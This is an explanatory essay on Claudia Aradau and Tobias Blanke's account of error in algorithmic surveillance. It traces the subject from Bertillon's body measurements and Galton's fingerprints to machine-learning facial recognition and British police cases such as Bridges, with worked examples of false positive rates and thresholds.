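# Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke on error in algorithmic surveillance

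## What Aradau and Blanke mean by error, and how older surveillance controlled it

Algorithmic surveillance uses software to watch people and pick some of them out, for instance by comparing faces on a street camera with stored photographs of suspects. Such software makes mistakes, and campaigners against it have often made those mistakes their main argument. Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke have studied why that argument so often fails to stop the software's use.

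Aradau is Professor of International Politics at King's College London, where she works on security, borders and digital surveillance. Blanke is Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Humanities at the University of Amsterdam and has a background in computer science and political philosophy. They set out their account of error in a 2021 article. Their later book, *Algorithmic Reason* (2022), is about how algorithms came to look like the answer to so many problems of government.

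In *Algorithmic Surveillance and the Political Life of Error*, Aradau and Blanke argue that machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, has changed the place of error in surveillance. In their terms, nineteenth-century police experts tried to tame error, or keep it within known bounds, while engineers who build machine learning systems optimise it, or adjust it to suit a particular use. A high error rate then no longer proves that a system has failed, because its makers can use the errors to adjust it further.

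Suppose the police put a camera outside a railway station and compare every passing face with a stored set of 500 faces, called the *watchlist*. The software gives each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1 and reports a match only when the score is above a *threshold*, say 0.6. One morning 10,000 people walk past, four of whom are on the watchlist. The system flags three of the four, and the one it misses is a *false negative*. It also flags ten people who are not on it, perhaps including a teacher who resembles a wanted burglar, and each of those ten is a *false positive*.

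Two percentages describe that morning's ten false alerts. Both are correct, but they are easy to confuse. The *false positive rate* divides the ten by the 9,996 people scanned whom the police were not seeking, which gives 0.1%. The *share of alerts that are false* divides the ten by all 13 alerts, which gives 77%.

### Error as non-knowledge

Aradau and Blanke use "error" more widely than this, to include a measuring instrument's faulty reading, a prisoner who cheats, and a fault in a military computer. They class error as a form of *non-knowledge*, a term for ways of not knowing that also covers uncertainty, secrecy and ignorance. The sociologists Ulrich Beck and Peter Wehling preferred "non-knowledge" because "ignorance" carries a moral reproach. Ignorance suggests that something is missing, whereas error is the presence of something false, such as the wrong result about the teacher from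 the camera outside the station.

Aradau and Blanke find that ignorance studies, the field that examines how societies produce and maintain ignorance, has mostly neglected error, and they suggest two reasons. Philosophers have long treated error as an obstacle to knowledge that should be cleared away and forgotten. The field also tends to treat error as a form of ignorance rather than a topic of its own. The philosopher Charles Mills, for example, defined "white ignorance" to cover both false beliefs and the absence of true ones, and Michael Smithson classed error under ignorance as a kind of distortion. This is partly a complaint about vocabulary, since Mills's definition plainly includes errors, but the definition doesn't settle who gets to call something an error or how much error other people have to put up with.

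Those are the questions behind the phrase "political life". Aradau and Blanke examine what people do with errors in public and scientific disputes, and whether anyone listens, rather than classifying errors as random or systematic, or avoidable or unavoidable.

Aradau and Blanke model their approach on *Arguments That Count*, Rebecca Slayton's history of the American debate over missile defence. In the 1950s, people debated missile defence in terms of physics and electrical engineering. In the 1960s, critics began to object that it would make the country depend to an unprecedented degree on complex computers that were prone to fail. Slayton argues that this objection gained force because computer experts were gaining authority. By the 1970s, they could speak publicly about such risks and expect to be heard. They also learned to distinguish errors that can be calculated from those caused by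 the unpredictable behaviour of people and institutions. Aradau and Blanke conclude that a technical distinction gains political weight when it resonates in a public controversy, but that opponents can also ignore or silence it.

### Bertillon's margins

Aradau and Blanke compare algorithmic surveillance with nineteenth-century police identification, which relied on statistics from astronomy. Repeated measurements of the same star always differ slightly, and astronomers had found that the differences follow a regular pattern called the error curve, now better known as the normal distribution. Most measurements fall close to the average, and fewer fall farther from it, so the average was the best guess at the true value. The Belgian mathematician Adolphe Quetelet applied the curve to people and treated the "average man" as astronomers treated the average measurement. Aradau (2025) explains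 in *Error* that a person's distance from the average then came to look like a flaw, and that criminologists used this idea to mark off a deviant minority.

Alphonse Bertillon, of the Paris police, used the curve differently, treating a person's deviations from the average as what made them recognisable. From 1883 his staff measured prisoners' bodies to find the earlier records of repeat offenders who gave false names. The English statistician and eugenicist Francis Galton watched them work. According to his account in *Finger Prints* (1892), each prisoner took seven or eight minutes to measure. Clerks sorted the cards recording the measurements first by head length, head breadth, middle finger and foot, each classed as small, medium or large, which gives 3⁴ = 81 compartments. Adding seven more measurements, each in three classes, and seven classes of eye colour brought the possible combinations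 to 3¹¹ × 7, or about 1.24 million.

No two measurements of the same foot agree exactly, so Bertillon set a permitted difference for each type of measurement. If an old card and a new one agreed within that margin on every measurement, they could belong to the same man. Aradau and Blanke find two sources of error in his instructions. One was the measuring itself, which he tried to control by prescribing the operator's and prisoner's movements in detail. The other was interpretation, because the prisoner might cheat or show ill will, and the operator had to interpret his behaviour as well as read the instrument. Bertillon's method controlled error through training, standard movements and a stated margin.

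Aradau and Blanke quote Bertillon's 1885 claim that agreement within the limits of possible error made identity almost certain. He was more careful in the enlarged 1893 edition of *Identification Anthropométrique*, where he called body measurement a mechanism of elimination, which shows above all that two people are not the same. He held that only particular marks, such as moles and scars, could give the certainty a court needs.

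Even so, the Paris results were good. Galton understood the official figures for 1890 to show that the system recognised 562 prisoners who had given false names and missed only four others, who were identified by other means. That is a false negative rate of under 1%, though neither count would include repeat offenders whom nobody ever recognised.

Outside France, the margins of error in Bertillon's measurements could count against his method. Galton reprints a summary by two US Army medical officers, Charles Greenleaf and Charles Smart, who wanted to catch deserters enlisting again under new names. They judged the measurements insufficient for a court-martial, both because they might be inaccurate and because the system allowed for errors at all. They relied on scars and tattoos instead, and in the first five months of 1891, 61 of their 62 suspected frauds proved real. Experts discussed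 the matter at a congress in London, which left some doubt about whether the Army, which had no specially trained measurers, had given the French method a fair trial. The episode fits Aradau and Blanke's claim that error beyond the accepted bounds could discredit a technology, a craft or even a theory. It also shows that the bounds depended on who was using the method, since American officers considering a court-martial rejected a margin that the Paris police accepted.

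### Galton's objection and the case for fingerprints

Galton himself objected to the theory. In his published calculations, Bertillon assumed that the measurements varied independently, so that each new one would split every compartment into three roughly equal parts. But a man with long arms usually has long fingers and feet too. Once the clerk knows the arm span, the finger length adds less information than Bertillon assumed, and large men end up concentrated under the same headings.

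To see how much this mattered, Galton sorted 500 people measured at his London laboratory by five measurements, each divided into three classes. This gave 3⁵ = 243 compartments, with an average of about two people in each. He found 83 compartments empty and 24 people in a single one. Those 24 were all in the highest class for head length, arm span, sitting height and finger length, and in the middle class for head breadth. If the measurements were independent, that compartment would be expected to hold about four people, which is 500 multiplied by the share of people in each of those five classes.

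Aradau and Blanke, following the historian Edward Higgs, report that Galton expected body measurement to produce too many false identifications for this reason. Galton's own assessment in *Finger Prints* is milder. He could still tell the crowded 24 apart by adding height and eye colour, and he judged that the French system, with photographs and bodily marks, could handle a register of 20,000 adults. He even ranked fingerprints second to some form of Bertillon's method for searching a register. He changed his mind within a few years. Pearson writes in *Life of Francis Galton* that by 1896 Galton wanted to index criminals by fingerprints alone.

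Galton thought fingerprints already had no rival for settling whether two records belonged to the same person. He compared some 700 points in prints taken from the same people years apart and found one that had changed. To estimate the odds of a chance match, he divided a print into 24 small squares, each large enough that someone who could see only the surrounding ridges would do no better than a coin toss at guessing what was inside. The chance of guessing all 24 correctly is 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million, before counting other features of the print. Galton had noticed Bertillon treating related quantities as independent, so he made the squares somewhat larger than his own experiments required.

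Aradau quotes Galton as writing that fingerprints may be treated "without the fear of any sensible error", as if he were calling them nearly infallible. But in that sentence of *Finger Prints*, he says only that fingerprints vary independently of Bertillon's measurements, so adding them to a register would multiply its power. Her wider point still holds, because a page later Galton says that fingerprints give certainty and are enough to convict.

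That certainty depended on a lot of equipment. Galton's instructions cover the ink, the roller, the slab, the printing cards and the magnifying glass, and whether to press the finger flat or roll it so that the edges of the pattern show. Aradau and Blanke see this as another example of taming. Fingerprints seemed to make the operator's skill unnecessary, and commentators praised them as having no margin of error, but the low error was the "fragile effect" of materials and routines that people had to maintain. Bertillon doubted in 1893 that the patterns differed sharply enough to index hundreds of thousands of people. A report to the British Parliament the next year, *Best Means Available for Identifying Habitual Criminals*, assessed both systems. Its review of the faults in existing police practice had separate headings for mistakes in identification and failures to identify previous offenders,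 which are now called false positives and false negatives.

### India, the courts and the lie detector

Fingerprints first came into regular official use in colonial Bengal, where William Herschel introduced them as administrator of the Hooghly district. In a letter to *The Times* in 1888, Galton gave three reasons why India needed them: much of the population could not write, most Europeans could not tell "men of the darker races" apart, and false witnesses were common. The second reason describes a failing of European observers, but the people they could not recognise were the ones who had to be fingerprinted. Aradau and Blanke argue that ideas about race pervaded Galton's case for the technique. They also shaped his research. He had hoped that the patterns would reveal a person's race, but he admitted that the evidence did not support this, since the groups he compared had much the same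 patterns in much the same proportions.

Stephen Stigler, a historian of statistics whom Aradau cites, thinks fingerprints replaced body measurement mainly because they looked striking in a courtroom, had a few dramatic successes, and people generally paid little attention to prints that were not unique or that changed. He thinks accuracy mattered less. Galton expected jurors to be wary at first and hoped that a few conspicuous cases would win the public over, and he promoted the method in popular magazines as well as in *Nature*. The courts also trusted fingerprints without a settled error rate. Critics of modern fingerprint evidence, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Fingerprints*, point out that nobody knows how often two people share a given number of matching features.

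Error rates became an argument against the polygraph, or lie detector, in a British dispute. In October 1983 *New Scientist* reported on its introduction at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The staff union replied that polygraph screening wrongly cleared one in four guilty people and wrongly flagged half of the innocent, a false positive rate of 50%. On those figures, if four spies worked among 1,000 employees, the test would flag about 498 loyal people to catch three of the four spies. Aradau takes the figures from the magazine, but they came from one side of the dispute. A decade of strikes followed, but the government also announced a ban on unions at GCHQ in 1984, so it is hard to say how much of the anger was about the polygraph's errors.

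## How machine learning optimises error

Bertillon's staff measured prisoners by hand, and the first computer facial recognition systems also relied on manual work. In the 1960s, the American computer scientist Woody Bledsoe took a book of 2,000 police mugshots and marked the positions of features such as the mouth, nose and eyes on an electronic tablet that recorded coordinates. A computer stored twenty distances for each face and compared them with the distances in a new photograph. The CIA paid for much of this research. Aradau and Blanke treat it as an attempt to automate Bertillon's method.

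Bledsoe's successors kept errors down partly by choosing easy faces. In 1971, A. J. Goldstein and two colleagues studied only white men aged 20 to 50 without beards, glasses or obvious scars. Their error rate was therefore a poor guide to how the method would work on anyone else.

Around 1990, a technique called *eigenfaces* removed the need to mark facial features by hand. It finds a small set of patterns that account for most of the variation in a collection of photographs, then describes each face as the average face plus a certain amount of each pattern. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, but the computer only has to compare the amounts of each pattern, which are far fewer. A trial at the Super Bowl in January 2001 used a version of the technique to compare surveillance images of the crowd with mugshots.

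Neural networks learn more of the task from examples. They consist of layers of simple calculations, which the software adjusts as it works through the examples, so nobody has to specify which parts of a face matter. They need many examples, which photo-sharing sites such as Flickr supplied. In 2007, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began assembling ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures that became the basis of a yearly competition. A neural network called AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, according to *ZynqNet* (2020), a study of hardware for image recognition. That is about three-fifths of the runner-up's rate, though Aradau and Blanke put it at less than half.

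Aradau and Blanke argue that error has become part of how the machine learns, and they call this optimisation. They tend to conflate training a model, gathering more data for it, and deciding how similar two faces must be to count as a match, although error has a different role in each.

### Training

During training, a formula called the *loss function* scores how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones. Suppose the model compares two photographs of the same woman and gives a similarity score of 0.4, when the desired score is 1. A simple loss function squares the difference, which gives (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. For photographs of two different people, the desired score is 0, so an output of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.49.

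The software then works backwards from the score through the layers of the network. For each adjustable number, or *weight*, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and it moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight w changes, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The software repeats this method, called *backpropagation*, for a vast number of examples. Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, a history of error in machine learning, traces it to a procedure that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt sketched for his early neural networks. By 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had shown that a version of it worked on networks with intermediate layers, though they could not prove that it would always find the best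 weights.

At this stage engineers are clearly trying to reduce error. They can't guarantee low error on faces the network has never seen, and a network can keep improving on its training examples while getting worse on others. Engineers therefore test the network on examples held back from training. Aradau and Blanke describe this as a tension between control over past data and ignorance of how the model will perform in new situations. In their account, any remaining error is a sign that the machine could learn more, which gives engineers a reason to continue.

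### Collecting more faces

Developers often respond to errors by collecting more data. Software trained on posed mugshots made more mistakes on everyday snapshots, so developers needed snapshots too. When critics showed that facial recognition often failed on darker-skinned people, companies made large-scale efforts to collect pictures of faces in Africa and Asia. Aradau and Blanke report that Chinese companies added images of Asian faces to existing databases, which lacked them, and that some of the images came from surveillance of the Uyghur population.

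An overall error rate can hide the gaps that such collections are meant to fill. CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity photographs, helped developers reach recognition rates well above 90%, but fewer than 15% of its images show people with darker skin. Suppose a system correctly recognises 95% of lighter-skinned faces but only 65% of darker-skinned ones. If darker-skinned faces make up 15% of the test, its overall recognition rate is still 90.5%.

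More varied data can help a good deal. Microsoft reported that changes to its data and algorithms had cut its errors in classifying the gender of darker-skinned people by up to 20 times. This ordinary kind of error reduction is hard to reconcile with the claim that machine learning doesn't try to remove error. Aradau and Blanke are more convincing when they argue that there is always a reason to collect more data, because each new population or setting can bring new errors. People who complain that a system fails to recognise them may find that the remedy is to put more faces like theirs into a database.

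Such databases are also hard to withdraw. Microsoft gathered some 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people from the internet without asking for their consent. It counted journalists and academics among the "celebrities". The company later tried to delete the collection, but other people had already copied it.

### Choosing which errors to make

Once engineers have trained a network, somebody still has to set the threshold. Raising it reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The manufacturer usually suggests a setting, but most systems let the police change it, as the computer scientist Anil Jain told a British court.

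An example in Aradau and Blanke's later book shows why accuracy is a poor guide to the choice. A crowd of 10,000 people includes ten known thieves. Software that flags nobody is right about the other 9,990 people, so it is 99.9% accurate but useless. This is known as the *accuracy paradox*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the police in the example can choose between two settings. Setting A catches nine of the thieves and has a false positive rate of 1%. It produces about 100 false alerts, which make up 92% of its alerts. Setting B catches six thieves and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It produces about ten false alerts, which make up 62% of its alerts. To compare the settings, the police have to decide how many false alerts are as bad as one missed thief. They can then calculate the total harm from each setting by multiplying the number of missed thieves by that figure and adding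 the number of false alerts.

| | Thieves missed | False alerts | Accuracy | Cost if a miss counts as 100 false alerts | Cost if a miss counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 10 | 0 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Setting A | 1 | 100 | 99.0% | 200 | 110 |
| Setting B | 4 | 10 | 99.9% | 410 | 50 |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alert, setting A is better. If it is only ten times as bad, setting B is better, and A is slightly worse than no system at all. The two settings tie when a miss is 30 times as bad. Testing the software cannot establish how much worse a miss is than a false alert, because that depends on how bad it is for a thief to walk past unnoticed and how bad it is for the police to stop an innocent person. The calculation also does not account for the fact that misses and false alerts harm different people.

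Engineers can build the same judgement into training by making the loss larger when the model misses a thief. Aradau and Blanke describe data scientists doing this by trial and error, over-rewarding the model for finding thieves and over-penalising it for missing them. This builds a preference for one kind of error into the model before any police officer adjusts the threshold.

The business networking site LinkedIn lets some fake accounts through to avoid blocking real users, the opposite preference from a police force that wants to miss nobody. The site gives browsers and internet addresses a reputation score based on past disruption, and combines these scores to estimate whether an account is fake. A false positive here is a real user whom the software mistakes for a fake one. Clarence Chio and David Freeman, whose textbook on machine learning and security Aradau and Blanke cite, warn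 that a new user who is blocked will probably give up rather than complain. On the next page of their own book, Aradau and Blanke write that LinkedIn and Facebook optimise to avoid false *negatives*, but this appears to be a slip, since it contradicts their example and their later contrast with police surveillance.

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, suggests estimating the optimal error rate for a task by measuring how well people do it. That works for recognising pictures but less well for recommending films, which people also find hard. Engineers can use the estimate to judge roughly how low the error might go, but not to decide how many false alerts to accept to avoid missing one thief.

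### When there is no right answer on file

A police officer can often check a facial recognition alert by asking the person for identification. *Anomaly detection* software looks for unusual behaviour, and there may be no confirmed answer to check its results against. Aradau and Blanke (2017), in *Governing others*, argue that it gives security agencies a new way to pick out dangerous people. The agencies look for departures from the patterns in their data, without needing to start from a known enemy or a high-risk group. A departure might be an isolated point, a sudden spike in activity or an oddly connected member of a network.

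Intelligence analysts have traditionally used *contact chaining*, which means starting with a suspect's phone number and tracing the people it calls, then the people they call. Anomaly detection needs no initial suspect. Leaked slides about XKeyscore, a system the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses to analyse internet data, suggest looking for people who use encryption or whose language is out of place in their region. The analysts want to find such outliers, which statisticians often discard because they can distort an average.

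False positives are a serious problem in very large sets of data. After a gunman attacked the Fort Hood army base in Texas in 2009, DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for finding anomalies in such data. It estimated that a year of data on the base's 65,000 personnel would form a network with about 4.7 billion links, and said that no established technique could search data on that scale with an acceptable false positive rate. If one of the 65,000 were dangerous, a system with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 65 others.

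Even that calculation assumes that somebody eventually finds out who was dangerous. In their book, Aradau and Blanke discuss SKYNET, an NSA programme that analysed phone records to find couriers for al-Qaeda. It examined who travelled together, shared contacts and stayed overnight with friends. The people it singled out included Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The NSA's slides labelled him a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, as well as an Al Jazeera employee. Zaidan denied any association with al-Qaeda. A reporter who meets militants may well travel and use a phone much as a courier would, so the software could have misidentified him even if it detected the pattern correctly.

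Zaidan sued the US government, alleging that it had put him on a list of people to kill. The judge dismissed his claim because he had not shown a link between SKYNET and any such list. The court therefore did not rule on whether the NSA had made a mistake about him, so outsiders can't count him as a confirmed false positive as they could the teacher at the railway station.

SKYNET's analysts, though, seem to have had some idea of the behaviour they wanted to find, so it is not a pure case of anomaly detection. Its slides are titled "Courier Detection via Machine Learning" and describe a search for different people who use phones in similar ways. The case is better evidence of how hard it is to establish an error in a secret programme than of a search with no target in mind.

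### How new is optimisation?

Aradau and Blanke are inconsistent about how far machine learning breaks with the past. In the abstract of their 2021 article, they write that machine learning does not tame error, but in the body they write that error "is still tamed" and that this taming is also an optimisation. The wording in the body is easier to defend, because people were weighing one kind of error against another long before machine learning.

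Bertillon's margins involved such a choice, since a wider margin would have missed fewer repeat offenders but matched more strangers. In the early twentieth century, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson explicitly distinguished the error of rejecting a true hypothesis from that of accepting a false one. If the hypothesis is that a passer-by is not on the watchlist, the first error is a false positive and the second a false negative. In 1939 Abraham Wald proposed measuring the importance of an error by the loss it causes, which in industrial production could often be a sum of money. A factory inspector could use Wald's approach to decide how many good parts to scrap to avoid shipping a bad one, and the choice between settings A and B has the same structure.

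Campolo includes Wald in his history and describes a more gradual change than Aradau and Blanke do. Quetelet borrowed his error curve from astronomers, who measured error from an unknown true value, and his "average man" became a normal type against which to judge individuals. In machine learning, somebody supplies the desired output in advance, and an error is the distance between that output and the model's. Campolo calls this a shift from a politics of normal types to a "politics of tasks", in which people use errors to refine the behaviour they want.

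Campolo traces several steps in how the idea of error changed. In the 1940s, Norbert Wiener and his colleagues described behaviour that corrects itself according to its distance from a goal, an idea that grew out of Wiener's work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. John von Neumann then asked how a network could work reliably even though its parts sometimes malfunctioned, and treated error as an essential part of the process. Rosenblatt took up that problem and redefined error as the difference between a network's response and the one its trainer wants. Campolo's shorter essay, *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI*, describes the change as one from a single law of error to many different patterns of error that a model can learn to reduce.

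This history weakens the claim that optimising error began with machine learning, but it also helps to identify what machine learning changed. Wald's inspector could use errors to choose a better rule, whereas in a neural network each error automatically alters the rule, often in ways no person can follow. The history also complicates a view that Aradau and Blanke take from the historian Matthew Jones, that machine learning owes more to an engineering culture of useful prediction than to a scientific culture of truth. Campolo accepts that the engineering culture matters, but he shows that some of the field's founders thought hard about what error is. The mathematician Vladimir Vapnik, for example, distinguished kinds of learning problem by their loss functions.

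Campolo's account fits facial recognition better than it fits the purest forms of anomaly detection, where nobody can supply the desired output in advance. It draws attention to the fact that, before anyone can measure error in facial recognition, somebody has to decide that the task is to match everyone who walks past a camera against a watchlist. An error rate measures how well the software performs that task, and it can fall year after year without anyone asking whether the police should be doing the task at all.

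## Arguments about error in court and in public: police facial recognition in Britain

The software's mistakes got most of the attention in Britain, though campaigners also asked whether the police should be scanning crowds at all. In 2018 the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch reported that police facial recognition was wrong nine times in ten. Aradau and Blanke repeat the figure without saying what it is a proportion of. It must be the share of alerts that are false, since a system with a 90% false positive rate would flag almost everyone who walked by. Most alerts can be false even when the software flags few passers-by, as in the example of the ten thieves in the crowd.

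In the United States, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's software on members of Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Congress has 535 voting members, so if the ACLU tested them all, the false positive rate was about 5%. At that rate, scanning 10,000 people at a railway station would produce some 500 false alerts. People of colour made up a disproportionate share of the 28, who included six members of the Congressional Black Caucus.

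San Francisco and Oakland banned police use of facial recognition in 2019. After the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, IBM stopped developing it, Microsoft promised not to sell it to police forces, and Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year. The biggest suppliers did not join these moratoria, and two British forces, South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), kept using the technology.

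### The High Court and the officer who checks

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court over live facial recognition. The force had used it about 50 times and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Bridges said he had been within range of the cameras twice, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. On the shopping street, the software produced ten alerts, two of them false, and the police made two arrests. At the exhibition, it produced one alert, which was correct. Nobody suggested that it had mistaken Bridges for anyone else, and the police couldn't check whether it had scanned him.

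The High Court dismissed Bridges's claim in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2019). It held that the law gave the police enough guidance, that both deployments were proportionate, and that the force had properly considered discrimination. On errors, the judges relied on the officer who reviews each alert. Police could not stop a passer-by because of an alert unless that officer agreed that the two faces matched, which the judges called an important failsafe.

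Aradau and Blanke object that the judges separated the software's errors from human errors and then treated the human check as enough to deal with the software's. They also find it odd that the police, including the Met, defended the software by saying that people would correct its mistakes, when developers had promoted facial recognition since the 1970s as more reliable than human eyes.

Anil Jain, who gave expert evidence for Bridges, said he knew of no facial recognition system without errors and that the right settings depend on the intended use. He added that South Wales Police apparently did not know which faces were in its software's training data, so it would struggle to tell whether the software was biased. But he had no access to the data either, and the judges found no firm evidence of bias.

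### What won the appeal

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal allowed three of Bridges's five grounds of appeal and rejected the other two.

| Ground | Complaint | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law" | Allowed | Officers had too much discretion over whom to seek and where |
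| 2 | The two deployments were disproportionate | Rejected | The effect on each passer-by was negligible |
| 3 | The data protection impact assessment was inadequate | Allowed | It did not address the problem found under ground 1 |
| 4 | The High Court should have ruled on whether a required data protection policy was adequate | Rejected | Both deployments predated the requirement, and official guidance was still to come |
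| 5 | The force neglected its equality duty | Allowed | It had never checked the software for racial or sexual bias |

Aradau and Blanke discuss only the equality ground. Public bodies in Britain must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges had to prove only that the police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software discriminated.

The force's evidence on this point came from a police constable, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed a year of deployments. They produced 290 alerts, of which 208, or 72%, were false. The false alert rate was 66% for men and 82% for women, though two women on the watchlist with unusually generic faces accounted for a number of the false alerts. About 98.5% of the people wrongly flagged were white, as were 98% of those correctly flagged. Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias.

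The judges replied that he was looking at the wrong statistics. About three of the 208 people wrongly flagged were not white. If 10,000 people from ethnic minorities had walked past the cameras, three false alerts would be a rate of 0.03%, but if only 300 had, it would be 1%. Nobody knew the number, because the system deleted the data of everyone it did not flag. The judges considered this deletion a crucial privacy protection, but it meant that the force's records could not be used to measure bias, so somebody would have had to test the software separately. The manufacturer, NEC, had refused on commercial grounds to release details of its training data. The Court of Appeal thought this might be understandable but held that it did not relieve the police of their duty.

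The judges also held that the officer's check did not answer the equality claim. The duty concerns how a public body reaches a decision, so a later safeguard could not replace an inquiry at the start. They added that people also make mistakes, noting that judges routinely warn juries about witnesses who identify a stranger.

Police discretion mattered at least as much as bias. One category on the watchlist was "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone of interest to the police. The force did not limit in its documents where officers could put the cameras, and said only that it had tried them in settings ranging from concerts to indoor arenas. Grounds 1 and 3 both succeeded because of this discretion, and the police would have lost on them even if the software had never made a mistake. The case therefore does not fit easily into an account of the politics of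 error. It supports Aradau and Blanke's view that critics need more than error rates, and is a successful example that their article leaves out.

No judge decided how much error was acceptable. Under the force's own procedure, false alerts should not exceed 1 in 1,000, which would have allowed 500 among 500,000 faces. The Court of Appeal quoted that limit only to observe that it didn't determine who could be put on a watchlist. On proportionality, the court held that a negligible effect on one person does not become weightier because many others experience it, and that the balance is "not a question of simple multiplication". But it was considering two specific deployments, and said that a challenge to a general policy might require a court to consider everyone affected. The court's order only declared that the force had acted unlawfully, and did not forbid the force to try again with better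 rules.

### Trials without an end

South Wales Police and the Met described their deployments as trials, which made errors look like a reason to continue. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, complained that South Wales Police had not said, after 50 deployments, what would count as effective or when the pilot might finish. Aradau and Blanke argue that an ordinary trial allows for errors so that people can correct them, while machine learning turns surveillance into "permanent experimentation", in which each error feeds into the next model.

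Evidence in the Bridges case suggests a slower process. Paul Roberts, who worked for NEC's facial recognition business, said that the software did not keep training after a customer installed it, and that NEC typically released an improved version once a year. So a false alert in Cardiff did not automatically change the model, though the police could learn from it and adjust the threshold or the watchlist. The trials were therefore open-ended mainly because the force had set no standard for ending them.

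The High Court took into account that the force was still trialling facial recognition and might improve its policies. The Court of Appeal disagreed, saying that the equality duty is the same during a trial and that collecting information about bias is, if anything, more important then.

In October 2025 the Met began using fixed cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London. Timilehin Ojo of INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, calls them Britain's first permanent facial recognition cameras (Ojo, in *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*). But SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that they were a six-month pilot, during which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests. After the pilot ended, the Met announced that it would put fixed cameras in the West End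 and Soho.

### A receding argument

Big Brother Watch cited high error rates in calling for a ban, but it also told Parliament that live facial recognition would remain too great a risk to civil liberties even if it became more accurate. The two arguments are consistent, but a campaign that attracts attention by citing error rates may lose that attention when the rates fall, even though the civil liberties argument is as strong as before.

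Aradau and Blanke conclude that highlighting error "might become a continually receding intervention", because engineers can always recalibrate errors but never eliminate them. Critics would have to keep finding new errors, and no error rate would oblige anyone to stop the surveillance. They recommend asking who decides what level of error is acceptable, and for which areas of life.

Arguments about error had already had some success. The duty to check for bias helped Bridges win his appeal, even though he had no proof that the software was biased. It is harder to tell how much such arguments contributed to the American bans and moratoria. Aradau and Blanke say that efforts to ban the technology succeeded most after the 2020 protests, but San Francisco acted a year earlier, and they don't try to separate the effect of error findings from that of wider anger at the police.

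### When the error rate fell

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers the year to September 2025, in which the force scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests. The force counted ten false alerts, a false positive rate of about 0.0003%, or one person in 300,000. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, no more than about 1% of the alerts were false, compared with the nine in ten that Big Brother Watch had reported in 2018.

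The Met used these figures to support expansion. In its statement, it called the technology "effective and accurate" and ended by announcing more deployments each week. The false alert rate was one of several reasons it gave. It devoted more space to the arrests, and also cited a poll in which 85% of Londoners supported the technology. After the Met won a court case in April 2026, its commissioner, Mark Rowley, again called the technology highly accurate, citing 12 false alerts in the previous year (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*).

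Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the 2025 figures were black. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports the Met's reply that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more black people out of ten about 5% of the time; if a third were, about 0.3% of the time. The Met, like South Wales Police, deletes the data of people it does not flag, so that share can't be calculated from its records. Even if the share were known, it would not show whether the software or a watchlist with many black faces on it caused the imbalance.

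The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had tested the software on the streets of London and Cardiff over five days. Test subjects walked past the cameras 4,000 times among crowds of up to 38,000 people a day. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reports no false positives at thresholds of 0.64 or above. The Met uses 0.64. Pete Fussey, who had co-written an independent evaluation of the Met's early trials, objected that the test did not really assess false matches at that setting.

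The figures support his point. Even if 38,000 people had passed on each of the five days, the total would be only 190,000. At the Met's later rate of one false alert in 300,000, the most likely number of false alerts is zero. A test with no false positives cannot show whether they fall equally on different groups, though it does show that they are rare, which is good for most people who walk past the cameras.

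It is less clear whether a high threshold reduces harm overall or moves some of it elsewhere. With the same software, fewer false alerts mean more misses, and the people missed may go on to hurt others. The Met didn't mention misses in its announcement, and nobody can count them on the street because nobody knows which wanted people walked past unnoticed. Better software can reduce both kinds of error at once, but the published figures don't show how much of the fall in false alerts came from better software rather than from the threshold or the choice of watchlist.

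A system can also have a low false positive rate and achieve very little. In *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, Liang (2026) reports that a trial by London's rail police cost £320,000, scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition, and that the expansion went ahead anyway. Aradau and Blanke discuss how high error rates fail to stop a technology, but in this case poor results also failed to stop it.

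### The man mistaken for his brother

Shaun Thompson, a black community worker who volunteers with young people affected by violence, walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge in February 2024. The software matched him with a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, then challenged the Met's policy in court.

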